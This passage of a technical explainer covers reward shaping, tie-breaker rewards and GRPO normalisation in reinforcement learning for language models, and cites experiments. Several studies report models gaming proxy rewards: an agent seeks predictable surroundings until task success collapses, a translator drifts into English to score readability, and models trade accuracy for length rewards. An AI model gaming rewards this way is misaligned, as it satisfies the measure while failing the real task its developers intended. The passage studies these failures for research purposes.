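An entropy bonus also cannot find a rare answer by itself, because it only pushes towards equal probabilities. Equal probabilities give a success rate of 50% when one of two outputs is correct, but only 0.1% when one of a thousand is. In the long corridor, the bonus could stop a walker from always heading into the wall, but she would then wander at random and need those 2,550 steps. A language model that gave all tokens equal probability would produce gibberish. An entropy bonus is therefore better at making the policy keep trying alternatives than at discovering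 where the reward is.

### Why almost any useful term makes hacking possible

Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same score. This theorem applies to novelty and entropy bonuses.

The condition is so strict because an added term can change which of two policies is better even when it leaves the order of the outcomes unchanged. Suppose the main reward is 1 for the best outcome, 0.5 for the middle one and 0 for the worst, and an added term raises the reward for the middle outcome to 0.6. One policy always produces the middle outcome, while another produces the best outcome 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. The second policy is better under the main reward, by 0.55 to 0.5, but the first is better with the added term, by 0.6 to 0.55.

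A smaller bonus would not prevent this. If it raised the middling outcome only to 0.502, a policy with a 50.1% chance of the best outcome and a 49.9% chance of the worst would create the same conflict. A policy's expected score is a weighted average of the outcomes' scores, and policies can use any weights. Two rewards therefore rank every mixture identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The argument is similar for longer tasks, where the weights are the discounted amounts of time that a policy spends on each action in each state.

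This leaves two cases in which an added term F is harmless. The expected total of F can be the same for every policy, as with potential-based shaping, or it can rise and fall in proportion to the main return. Neither case adds a new slope to a plateau, because a constant has no slope and a multiple of a nearly flat function is nearly flat. Any term that does add one must therefore make the combined reward rank some pair of policies wrongly.

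However, adding a reward can put two policies in the wrong order without changing which policy is best. With b = 0.1 in the corridor, the loop from one step away earns no main reward but has a total return of 0.47. Another policy could finish with probability 0.2 and otherwise walk to the wall and stay there forever. Its main return is 0.2, but its total is only 0.22, so it ranks below the loop once the term is added. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable, but finishing is still the best policy, with a total of 1.10.

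The theorem also doesn't show how much main return a learner can lose. If the expected total of F lies between 0 and 5 for every policy and λ is 0.01, the best policy for R + λF falls short of the highest possible main return by at most 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, because the added term can't make up for a larger loss. A learner stuck on a policy that is worse for the combined reward can lose far more.

### Fading the bonus out

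The possible loss shrinks with λ, so one remedy is to lower λ to zero during training. PIES does this with advice. Forbes and colleagues adapted it to novelty by multiplying the RND bonus by a factor that fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 15,000 updates. For the remaining half of training, the agent learned from the game's own rewards alone.

The agent did well in Montezuma's Revenge at first, but its score dropped quickly as the halfway point approached and never recovered. Its final score was lower than that of agents that kept the full RND bonus throughout, although the difference was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.059).

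Fading itself may have contributed little to the good start. Forbes and colleagues suspect that the original weight of the bonus was too high, and that PIES passed through better values as it lowered the weight. A later run of another method with half the usual weight also learned faster, which supports this explanation.

In Manufactoria, by contrast, withdrawing the partial credit helped. By then the model was producing enough complete solutions for the pass/fail reward to reinforce. An agent in Montezuma's Revenge may still need the bonus to reach the next reward, and perhaps to keep reaching the ones it has already found. More generally, the relationship between how fast a reward changes and how stable the learner is remains unresolved, according to Bahrpeyma.

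### Paying the bonus back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM) gives the agent bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all at the last step. The subtraction accounts for discounting, so the bonuses and the final penalty add up to zero when discounted to the start of the episode. The sum telescopes as it does for ordinary shaping rewards, so no policy can gain from the bonuses overall.

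This requires tasks that end, and the bonus at each step must not depend on what the agent does later. It also requires the final penalty to be large enough to matter from the start of the episode. If the agent collects N steps of bonus and pays on the following step, the penalty is

(discounted sum of the bonuses) / γ^N

With a bonus of 0.1 per step, the penalties are:

| Steps with a bonus | Penalty at γ = 0.9 | Penalty at γ = 0.99 |
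|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.87 | 1.06 |
| 100 | about 37,600 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | a number with 46 digits | about 231,600 |

In theory, discounting reduces each of these penalties to the right size, but a neural network has to learn from them, and a 1% error in a penalty of 231,600 is far larger than any reward in the task. In earlier experiments, PBIM sped up learning in small grid worlds. In Montezuma's Revenge, which has long episodes, the agent using PBIM never earned any of the game's rewards. Its action choices became almost fixed very early in training, which left it little chance to explore. Forbes and colleagues ran each of the two versions of PBIM only once, but the size of the penalties convincingly explains the failure.

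*Generalised reward matching* (GRM) allows earlier repayment. It subtracts each bonus exactly once, either in a single step or in instalments, and never before the agent has earned it. In the version that Forbes and colleagues tested, the repayment comes after a fixed delay of D steps, or at the end of the episode if that is sooner:

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Fₜ₋D / γ^D

With D = 0, nothing remains of the bonus. If D is as long as the episode, GRM becomes PBIM.

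At D = 1, the agent effectively receives a reward when novelty rises and a penalty when it falls. With γ = 0.9, a television that gives a bonus of 0.1 at every step then adds 0.1 at the first step and 0.1 − 0.1/0.9 ≈ −0.011 at each later step, so the agent gains nothing by watching. The penalties also stay small, whereas a delay of 50 steps would multiply each bonus by 194 before subtracting it.

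Single runs with different delays confirmed that short delays worked better, so the researchers used D = 1 for the main comparison. They tested two versions, one of which also subtracted the average bonus at each step to counter the incentive to prolong an episode and postpone the deduction of earlier bonuses. Over ten runs each, both versions had lower final scores than RND without any conversion (p = 0.009 and 0.031).

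Exploding penalties can't fully explain this, since D = 1 avoids them. The guarantee itself is probably part of the reason. PBIM and GRM ensure that future bonuses don't depend on what the agent does now, so the converted bonuses, like other potential-based shaping, can help only through the learner's early, inaccurate estimates.

### Correcting only the harmful bonuses

Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping (ADOPS) permits bonuses whose total depends on the agent's actions. It intervenes only when a bonus would make a worse action look better or a good action look worse. It identifies these cases by keeping separate estimates of the main return and the added return.

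Let V_E and V_I be the main and added returns to expect from the current state if the agent follows its policy, and let Q_E be the main return to expect after a particular action. ADOPS calculates the gap between the policy's total and the action's total:

Ω = (V_E + V_I) − (Q_E + F + γV_I(s′))

If the action is worse than the policy's average on the main reward, ADOPS adds min(0, Ω − ε) to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number. Otherwise it adds max(0, Ω).

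For example, let V_E be 0.5 and V_I be 0.2, so that the policy's total is 0.7. An action with a main return of 0.4 is worse than average, but if it earns a bonus of 0.3 now and γV_I(s′) is 0.2, its total of 0.9 makes it look better than average. ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 0.1, which puts the total just below 0.7. If the bonus had been 0.05, the total would have been 0.65 and ADOPS would not have changed it. Another action might have a main return of 0.6 but lead somewhere familiar, with no bonus now or later. ADOPS then adds 0.1 to raise its total to 0.7, so that the agent doesn't avoid a good action for lack of a bonus.

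On a plateau, the main return looks the same for every action, so ADOPS never cuts a bonus. An action that leads to more novelty than usual keeps its advantage, and the agent still has a reason to explore. Once the agent has found the main reward, ADOPS starts to cut bonuses that compete with it. PBIM and GRM, by contrast, remove the bonus's influence on the best choice everywhere.

ADOPS is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the best policies. That proof applies to a designer who knows nothing further about the environment, whereas ADOPS uses value estimates that the agent learns from experience. ADOPS protects only the best policies and may still change the order of the others, so its reward can be hackable in Skalse and colleagues' sense.

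The proof needs accurate estimates, but estimates are least reliable early in training, before the agent has seen much of the main reward. The proof also assumes that training never settles on a policy if changing one action in one state would give a policy that is strictly preferable under any mixture of the two. The correction can also create a new flat region. In the example, the worse action was originally 0.1 below average on the main reward, but after ADOPS reduces its bonus, its total is only ε below the policy's, so the ranking is correct but the learner has very little incentive to act on it.

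Early estimates can be poor, so Forbes and colleagues also tested ADOPES, a version that leaves the bonus unchanged at first and gradually increases the correction to full strength. They ran ADOPS, ADOPES, and ADOPES with half the usual bonus 20 times each. All three finished with significantly higher scores than PIES, GRM and PBIM, and with higher average scores than unmodified RND.

The advantage over RND is less certain. Only ADOPES with the full bonus was significantly better (p = 0.038), but a standard correction for the three comparisons with RND would require p below about 0.017. All of these results come from one game and one kind of novelty bonus.

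## Secondary rewards as tie-breakers

A tie-breaker is a secondary reward meant to decide only between behaviours with equal main reward, such as two correct solutions of different quality. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a small enough weight achieves this. GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, which cancels the weight whenever the main rewards are tied. In one experiment, an agent trained with an added reward worth at most a hundredth of the main one almost never succeeded, compared with a success rate of about 50% without it.

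### The main reward first

A *lexicographic* preference ranks policies by their main return and uses the secondary return only when the main returns are equal, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

Suppose the walker has three routes to the office. The high street and the park always get her there, but the canal path floods one day in ten. Her main return is the chance of arriving, and her secondary return measures how quiet the route is.

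| Route | Main return | Secondary return | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.15 | Total at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high street | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.020 | 1.030 | 1.060 |
| park | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.050 | 1.075 | 1.150 |
| canal | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 1.050 | 1.200 |

The lexicographic choice is the park. To guarantee it, the designer can compare the most the secondary reward could gain with the least the main reward could lose. Leaving the best main return for any other costs at least the gap between the best and the next best, here 0.1. The secondary term can make up for at most λ times its range, here 0.8λ. The choice is therefore safe if

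λ < (gap in main return) / (range of secondary return) = 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125

This bound is stricter than necessary because it compares the canal with the high street, the noisier of the two tied routes. The canal only has to score below the park, which it does when 0.9 + λ < 1 + 0.5λ, or λ < 0.2. When λ is between 0.125 and 0.2, the park is still the best route, but the canal ranks above the high street.

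### Why the gap is rarely known

To calculate the gap, a designer needs the best and second-best main returns, which usually means solving the task first. This also applies to tasks with right-or-wrong answers. A right answer always scores 1 more than a wrong one, but a model can only choose how to approach a problem, so the gap is the difference between the success rates of its two best approaches. On a hard problem, careful work might succeed 5% of the time and a quick guess 2%, which makes the gap only 0.03. If guesses always earn a secondary reward of 1 and careful work earns none, any λ above 0.03 makes guessing the better policy. The same weight could be harmless on a problem where careful work succeeds 90% of the time.

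Choosing a tiny weight to be safe can make the secondary reward's effect hard to detect. At λ = 0.01, the park's total reward is only 0.003 above the high street's. If both routes succeeded only half the time, the walker would need roughly 200,000 attempts on each to distinguish that difference from luck.

If policies can choose at random, no fixed gap separates the best main return from the next best. A walker who usually takes the park but occasionally takes the canal has a main return just below 1.0, and she can bring it as close to 1.0 as she likes by taking the canal less often. The best policy is still safe when λ is below 0.2, because a mixture's total is an average of the routes' totals and can't exceed the highest of them.

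The secondary reward can still change the ranking of the other policies, as Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies. At λ = 0.1, always taking the high street gives a main return of 1.0 and a total of 1.02. Taking the park nine times in ten and the canal otherwise gives a main return of 0.99 but a total of 1.045. A learner that stops before reaching the best policy may therefore end up with a slightly lower main return than it had earlier in training.

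### Learning without a weight

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes algorithms that replace the weight with a tolerance. Its definition keeps the policies whose main return is within a tolerance ε of the best, then chooses among them by secondary return. With ε = 0.05, the high street and the park remain, and the park is chosen. With ε = 0.15, the canal also remains, and it is chosen because it is the quietest. The tolerance is the most main return the designer is willing to give up, so the range of the secondary return doesn't matter.

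Learners usually need a nonzero tolerance ε, because estimated returns are almost never exactly equal. With ε = 0, a chance difference of 0.0001 between estimates of the main return would determine the choice, and the secondary reward would have no effect.

A learner that estimates values can keep one table of values for each reward. In each state, it discards the actions whose main value is too far below the best and picks the remaining action with the highest secondary value. Small losses of main return can add up, so a learner that gives up 0.05 at each of ten steps can lose 0.5 overall.

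Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the few earlier methods for such tasks had no theoretical guarantees, because the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that follow, does not apply to them. Some of these methods could also fail to reach the goal. Tercan and Prabhu propose fixes and an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly using a projection. In general, a projection removes any part of the secondary reward's update that would lower the main return.

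Lexicographic learning does not prevent the secondary reward from misleading the learner on a plateau. If every policy the learner tries has a main return of 0, all of them are tied, and the learner maximises the secondary reward. This helps only if a higher secondary reward leads towards success.

### Ties that shaping keeps and discounting breaks

Potential-based shaping cannot break ties between policies, because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount. At most, it influences which of the tied policies a learner settles on.

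Discounting and step costs often break ties that the designer never meant to break. With γ = 0.99, a walk of 15 steps is worth about 0.017 more than a walk of 17 steps, although both end at the office. A cost of 0.01 per step has a similar effect without discounting, giving totals of 0.85 and 0.83. If the longer walk earns 1 for quietness and the shorter one 0, a quietness bonus with λ = 0.01 adds only 0.01 to the longer walk, so the shorter one still has the higher total in both cases.

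### How GRPO cancels the weight

Suppose four responses in a GRPO group have the same main reward R and secondary scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their total rewards are R, R + λ, R + 2λ and R + 3λ. The mean is R + 1.5λ and the standard deviation is 1.118λ, so the advantages are

−1.5λ / 1.118λ, −0.5λ / 1.118λ, 0.5λ / 1.118λ, 1.5λ / 1.118λ

= −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34

The weight λ cancels, so λ = 1 and λ = 0.001 give the same result. If all four answers are wrong, the wrong answer with the highest secondary score gets an advantage of 1.34, more than a right answer gets in a group with two right and two wrong.

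In a mixed group, λ does limit the effect of the secondary score. Suppose the first response is right, the others are wrong and λ = 0.01. The rewards are then 1, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the advantages are 1.73, −0.60, −0.58 and −0.55. A two-point difference in the secondary score changes the advantage by 0.05 here, compared with 1.79 in the tied group. The bound on λ therefore preserves the ranking of total rewards but does not limit how much the secondary score affects GRPO's updates in a tied group.

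Most software adds a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.000001, the highest advantage in the tied group is still 1.34 at λ = 0.001. It falls to 0.71 at λ = 0.000001 and to 0.015 at λ = 0.00000001. A weight this small would reduce the tie-breaker's effect in tied groups, but would also make that effect negligible in mixed groups.

### An agent that sought predictable surroundings

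*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how damaging this can be. Wang trained Qwen3 models to complete household tasks in the text game ALFWorld, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. At each step, the model also predicted features of what it would observe next, such as its location. The added reward was λ times the change in the prediction's accuracy since the previous step, with λ = 0.1.

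These changes telescope, so they could add at most 0.1 to an episode's total reward. But GRPO normalised the rewards of individual steps, which kept varying even though their sum was bounded. The software pooled all the steps from a group's four episodes, up to 200. An advantage in a pool of that size can reach about 14, and Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9 in groups where every episode had failed.

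For all three model sizes, success fell to zero as the predictions became perfect. The model had learned to stay where the next observation was easy to predict, the opposite of how a curious agent behaves when it keeps watching static. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to final success rates of 1% or less. Removing the division by the standard deviation from the start prevented the collapse, but removing it afterward did not reverse it.

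| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| ordinary GRPO with the prediction reward | 1.0% |
| the same, leaving out groups in which every episode failed | 39.6% |
| no division by the standard deviation, with the prediction reward | 51.6% |
| no division by the standard deviation, no prediction reward | 52.6% |

Most of these figures come from single runs, so differences of a few points mean little, but the collapse is far too large to be chance. The last two rows also suggest that the prediction reward did not help even when it did no harm.

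An added reward can also dominate when the main rewards in a group differ slightly. In WebShop, a simulated online shop with graded scores, no groups had identical main rewards, but the prediction reward still held training back from the start or led to a later collapse.

### Failed responses with a positive advantage

Graded rewards can cause a similar problem without a separate tie-breaker, because GRPO compares each response with the group's average rather than with a standard for success. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions was correct. Correct judgements received a reward of 1 or 0.5, depending on how clearly the model preferred the right solution, and incorrect ones received −1 or −2.

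In one example, the model preferred the wrong solution and scored −1. The group's average was −1.125, so this failure had an advantage of +0.125 before any division by the standard deviation. In one early training batch, 18% of all responses were failures with a positive advantage.

CoRPO's remedy is to raise the reference point to the threshold for success whenever the group's average falls below it:

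A = r − max(threshold, group average)

With a threshold of 0, the response in the example gets an advantage of −1. Worse failures still get −2, so training continues to distinguish the two without directly reinforcing either.

A model trained with CoRPO to judge code scored 61.7% on maths, compared with 60.2% for GRPO. After training on maths, the scores on code were almost equal, at 47.2% and 47.0%. But CoRPO models scored about 1.5 points lower than GRPO models on the subject they had trained on. CoRPO also learned more slowly at first. Halfway through training on code, it judged 75.6% of the hard problems correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for GRPO, although the gap had almost closed by the end.

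Giving a failed response a positive advantage can be useful, and this is how partial credit got the model off its plateau in Manufactoria. It is riskier with a tie-breaker, because designers usually choose one for a quality that matters in good answers, and that quality may be unrelated to how close a wrong answer is to being right.

### Keeping a tie-breaker in its place

Several rules can keep a tie-breaker from dominating training. The table shows the advantages that four of them give, at λ = 0.01, to tied responses with secondary scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

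| Rule | Four wrong answers | Four right answers |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary GRPO | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| no division by the standard deviation | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |
| tie-breaker only among right answers, with division | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| fixed reference point, A = 2R − 1 + λF | −1, −0.99, −0.98, −0.97 | 1, 1.01, 1.02, 1.03 |

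*Dropping the division* restores the weight's effect, and Wang's experiment is good evidence that this can prevent a collapse. Training still slightly favours wrong answers with high secondary scores. On a long plateau, the main reward does not counteract these small pushes, so they can build up. Adam may also enlarge them if nearly every group is tied, since it rescales updates according to the size of recent gradients.

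Applying the tie-breaker only to right answers keeps it from rewarding wrong answers that look good. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language model that judged the reasoning in each maths solution as flawed (0), largely correct (0.5) or fully correct (1). PAPO calculates one advantage from correctness across the whole group and another from the judge's scores among the right answers only, then adds them.

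For example, suppose a group has two right answers, which the judge scores 1 and 0.5, and two wrong ones. The advantages for correctness are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Among the right answers, the judge's scores give advantages of 1 and −1, so the totals are 2, 0, −1 and −1. Training therefore reinforces the better right answer and neither reinforces nor discourages the weaker one.

In an all-correct group, however, a weaker solution can still get a strongly negative advantage. PAPO can control this through the weight on the tie-breaker, which doesn't cancel because it is applied after the division. With a weight of 0.1, the advantages in the all-correct group would run from −0.13 to 0.13. But Tan and colleagues found that halving the weight from 1 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by about 3 points, so a strong tie-breaker was useful in this case.

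On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B reached 46.3% when trained on correctness alone and 51.3% with PAPO. Normalising the judge's scores over the whole group, with wrong answers counted as 0, gave 49.6%. Multiplying correctness by the judge's score before normalising gave 46.7%. Tan and colleagues attribute this low score partly to weak signals in groups where every answer was right, but the multiplied reward and PAPO produce the same advantages in those groups. The gap between the two methods must come from groups with both right and wrong answers, or from chance.

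Further tests replaced the judge's scores with other signals:

| Added signal | Best accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| none | 45.0% | 43.0% |
| judge's scores, among right answers | 50.0% | 49.7% |
| random scores of 0, 0.5 or 1, among right answers | 42.4% | 37.4% |
| length, among right answers | 47.0% | 40.5% |
| length, over the whole group | 43.1% | 1.7% |

Restricting the length signal to correct answers prevented a total collapse, but the model still ended up worse than with no tie-breaker. The results with random scores show that breaking ties alone doesn't help and can do harm. Wang found the same in ALFWorld, where random rewards cut the success rate to 23.4%. Those rewards had the same variance as the prediction reward, but the model couldn't influence them. The judge's scores probably worked because they measured something useful. On a sample of 332 correct answers,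 they matched the majority verdict of three human graders 94.6% of the time.

PAPO doesn't help on a plateau where every answer is wrong, because its tie-breaker needs at least two right answers in a group. It helps later, when more responses have an advantage of zero. By the end of ordinary training this share was 69%, while PAPO kept it at about 44%.

The restriction also requires knowing which answers are right. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 30 competition problems without giving it the answers, and treated the most common answer to each problem as correct. Each response earned 1 for agreeing with the majority and −1 otherwise. Responses in the majority also received a tie-breaker between −0.05 and 0.05, so they always outscored the rest. Gwak and Ritter acknowledge that when all responses agree, normalisation roughly cancels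 the tie-breaker's small weight. If the responses agree on a wrong answer, the tie-breaker is then the whole training signal, and it favours some derivations of that wrong answer over others.

Two tie-breakers each improved average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 2 points. One favoured confident responses, and the other favoured responses whose uncertainty changed smoothly from one part to the next but varied widely overall. A separate AI judge compared the correct solutions selected by each measure with randomly chosen correct ones. More than half of the comparisons were ties. Wins minus losses were 13.2% of all comparisons for the confident solutions and −7.7% for the second measure's selections. Since both measures improved accuracy about equally, the gains can't simply reflect better reasoning in the solutions they favoured.

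Gwak and Ritter also tested a gentler method that avoids group normalisation. They fine-tuned the model on its own verified solutions, giving more weight to those that scored better on the second measure. Every weight was positive, so the method never directly lowered the probability of a correct solution. This raised average accuracy by 1.93 points compared with equal weights, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.44 to 3.44.

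*A fixed reference point* keeps every wrong answer's advantage negative and the tie-breaker at its intended weight. Nie and colleagues tested only right-or-wrong rewards, so their experiments don't show how well this works with a tie-breaker. Gwak and Ritter's reward has the same form, 2R − 1 + λF, but they then normalised it within each group, which removed both the fixed reference point and the effect of the weight.

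### Bonuses that depend on the rest of the group

Some tie-breakers score a response by comparing it with the others in its group. For example, a designer who wants several different correct answers may give each response a bonus for differing from the rest. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that, with such rewards, subtracting the group's average reward changes what training optimises, even without division by the standard deviation.

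When there are only two responses and they differ, both get the same bonus. This raises their average reward by the same amount, so the bonus cancels out of both advantages. Two different correct answers therefore get an advantage of zero, as do two copies of one correct answer, whatever the bonus's weight.

Larger groups weaken the effect without removing it. Suppose a response in a group of n becomes more distinctive and its own bonus rises by b. Each of the other n − 1 responses gains b/(n − 1), so the group's total rises by 2b. GRPO in effect compares the response with the average of the others, and so credits it with only b − b/(n − 1). As a share of the true gain, this is

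(n − 2) / (2(n − 1))

or 0 for groups of two, 1/3 for groups of four and 3/7 for groups of eight. It never reaches one half.

Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the reward of the whole group. They tested it by asking Qwen3.5-9B to answer survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country. The aim was to match the spread of opinion there, and the reward included a penalty for giving the same answer as others in the group. The untrained model had a squared error of 0.20. With groups of two, GRPO raised the error to 0.49 because the model gave the majority answer almost every time, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With groups of eight, the error was 0.18 for GRPO and 0.08 for Team-GRPO.

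For a simple diversity bonus, a larger weight can make the same correction. The weight must be three times as large for groups of four and 7/3 times as large for groups of eight, but no weight works for groups of two. No weight can fully correct a bonus that depends on both quality and diversity, either. Gao and colleagues used such a bonus on open-ended prompts, with groups of two. In ten attempts, the untrained model gave an average of 4.33 distinct answers, compared with 2.65 after training with GRPO and 4.56 after training with Team-GRPO. Increasing the weight of the diversity bonus made the responses in GRPO's training groups more alike.

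## Length, format and style rewards for language models

A language model can often earn rewards for length, format, language and style more easily than it can solve the task, so it tends to learn to earn them first, which sometimes reduces accuracy. When training simply adds the rewards together, it can make a correct answer less likely because wrong answers sampled for the same prompt are shorter or tidier.

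### Format checks

A format reward helps software find the parts of a response it needs. The check is usually a fixed rule that looks for certain tags or fields. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, used one to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call external software tools. The total reward was

R = R_correct + R_format

R_format was 1 if the response contained all the required parts in the right order, each between its own tags, and 0 otherwise. R_correct ran from −3 to 3, depending on how closely the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference.

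After 100 steps of GRPO, the share of correctly formatted responses on a standard test had risen from 4.7% to 76.3%, and accuracy from 17.9% to 30.2%. The researchers did not report a run that rewarded only correctness, but another result suggests that the format reward lowered accuracy only slightly, if at all. When they dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format, yet its accuracy was about the same, at 29.3%.

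Dropping the division prevented a collapse in Wang's household tasks, but here it seems to have done harm. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training, but the scale of the rewards may also explain it. With the division, a difference in format produces full-sized advantages whenever the tool calls in a group are equally good. Without it, the format reward can be outweighed by a correctness reward whose range is six times as wide.

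### Limits on length

Long reasoning is slow and expensive, so designers often reward brevity. For maths problems, Liu and colleagues added 1 to the reward for any response of at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not it was correct. The table shows how GRPO training with this reward affected results on AIME, a difficult maths competition.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Over the limit before | Over the limit after |
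|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 91.5% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 71.3% | 2.5% |

On MATH, an easier test, accuracy changed by less than one point for all three models. The loss of accuracy on AIME may be larger than the table shows, because training on correctness alone might have raised accuracy above the starting level.

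Other methods limit length less abruptly. Yang and colleagues describe DAPO, which subtracts a penalty that grows as a response runs further past a threshold, and LEASH, which strengthens its penalty when responses exceed the target length and relaxes it when they are shorter. ThinkPrune gives no reward to a response over the limit, but tightens the limit in stages so that the model can adapt.

Discounting could also favor shorter correct answers without an added reward term. If the reward R arrives at the last of T tokens, its value at the first token is γ^(T−1) · R. With γ = 0.9999 and a reward of 1 for correctness, a correct answer is worth 0.90 at 1,000 tokens and 0.61 at 5,000, while a wrong answer is worth 0 at any length. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have hardly explored this option.

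### Readability and language

A style reward needs some way to score wording. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese with the reward

R = BLEURT + jReadability

After Sarashina, a Japanese language model, was trained with GRPO, its translations' score on jReadability, which measures how easy Japanese text is to read, rose from 0.70 to 0.86. Their score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation accuracy, fell from 0.66 to 0.62. GPT-4o-mini, which judged both qualities together, preferred the trained model's translations to the untrained model's 66% of the time, so the gain in readability may have outweighed the loss of accuracy.

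The same reward worked badly for Llama-3.2-3B. Its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations only 35.6% of the time. The model had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words, and eventually it avoided Japanese altogether. One output was a simple English paraphrase that scored 0.99 for readability.

A language reward like DeepSeek's can close this loophole, though it slightly reduced the performance of DeepSeek's reasoning model. Ichihara and colleagues used a penalty instead when they trained Llama to translate into Chinese. They subtracted their readability measure, TRank, from the reward because it gives higher scores to more difficult text. If a language detector did not recognise the output as Chinese, they set TRank to 10, far above its usual value of about −3.

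GRPO training without the penalty raised the share of translations that were not in Chinese from 14.7% to 68.7%, while training with it lowered the share to 1.2%. The accuracy score was also higher with the penalty, at 0.70 instead of 0.62. A language term has no obvious downside in translation, where an answer in the wrong language is a failure anyway. It could have one for a reasoning model, which can switch languages halfway through and still reach the right answer.

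### Correct answers with negative advantages

In *GDEPO*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets software check every step. They gave equal weight to scores for correctness, length and repetition. The correctness score was 1 or −1. The length score ran from nearly 1 for a short proof to nearly −1 for a long one, and the repetition score fell from positive to negative as the proof repeated more phrases.

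Suppose the only correct proof in a group of four is long and repetitive:

| Proof | Correctness | Length | Repetition | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.4 | −1.65 |
| B | −1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| C | −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| D | −1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.11 |

The mean total is 0.35 and the standard deviation is 0.456. Training therefore makes the correct proof less likely and all three wrong ones more likely.

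A correct response can get a negative advantage even when the correct responses score above the group's mean on average. Yan and colleagues argue that the correct responses must average below the group's mean for this to happen, but that condition is sufficient, not necessary. If two correct proofs have totals of 2.8 and 0 and two wrong ones have totals of 0.4 and −2, the group's mean is 0.3. The correct proofs average 1.4, but the one with a total of 0 is below the mean and gets a negative advantage.

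In the experiments, adding the three scores together slightly reduced the number of problems the model solved. On MiniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, the model proved 84.8% after training on correctness alone and 83.2% after training on all three scores, while the average response shrank from 9,641 to 7,903 tokens. On a harder set of 360 olympiad problems, responses became 48% shorter, and the model solved 59 problems instead of 61.

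Their remedy lets correctness decide the sign of the advantage and the other scores its size. Let S be a response's combined score for length and repetition, rescaled so that the worst response in the group gets 0 and the best gets 1. The advantage is then

A = S for a correct response

A = −(1 − S) for a wrong one

Under this rule, the correct proof in the example no longer has a negative advantage. However, it has the worst combined score for length and repetition, so its advantage is 0 and training does not reinforce it. The rule applies only while the share of correct responses is below a threshold, above which the method returns to the ordinary calculation.

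With this remedy, the model proved 85.3% of MiniF2F, but its responses averaged 9,008 tokens, so it lost much of the saving in length. It solved 62 of the olympiad problems and kept nearly all of the saving there. Some of the improvement may come from the training data, since 30% of the problems in this run were hard, compared with 20% in the other two runs.

### Why models learn easy rewards first

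In the maths runs by Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B earned nearly the full length reward, which favours brevity, within about 100 steps. Its correctness reward dropped over the same period but later recovered.

The slope p(1 − p) from the policy with one adjustable number helps to explain this. Suppose a model stays within the length limit 30% of the time and solves the problem 1% of the time. If a separate parameter controlled each behaviour, the slope would be 0.21 for length and 0.0099 for correctness, so the slope for length would be about 21 times as large. Once nearly every response is short enough, the slope for length shrinks and correctness can start to dominate. Brevity is also easier to learn because the same change in behaviour earns the reward on every problem.

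Even at half its weight, the length term would still push more than ten times as hard. This fits Liu and colleagues' results for DeepSeek-R1-7B, where lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by at most slightly more than one percentage point. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25.

Li and colleagues' experiment with a brevity reward showed that correctness does not always recover. A model that has learned to guess without showing its work rarely produces a worked solution, so the correctness reward has few to reinforce.

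Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer works better than lowering its weight. With GRPO, this change raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 2.1% to 29.2%. Correctness fell only slightly at the start of training. In the example with four proofs, counting length and repetition only for correct proofs would raise the correct proof's advantage from −1.65 to 1.73.

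### High-variance rewards and separate normalisation

When training adds several rewards together, the ones that vary most within a group have the most influence. Ichihara and colleagues proved that for uncorrelated rewards and very large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / σ

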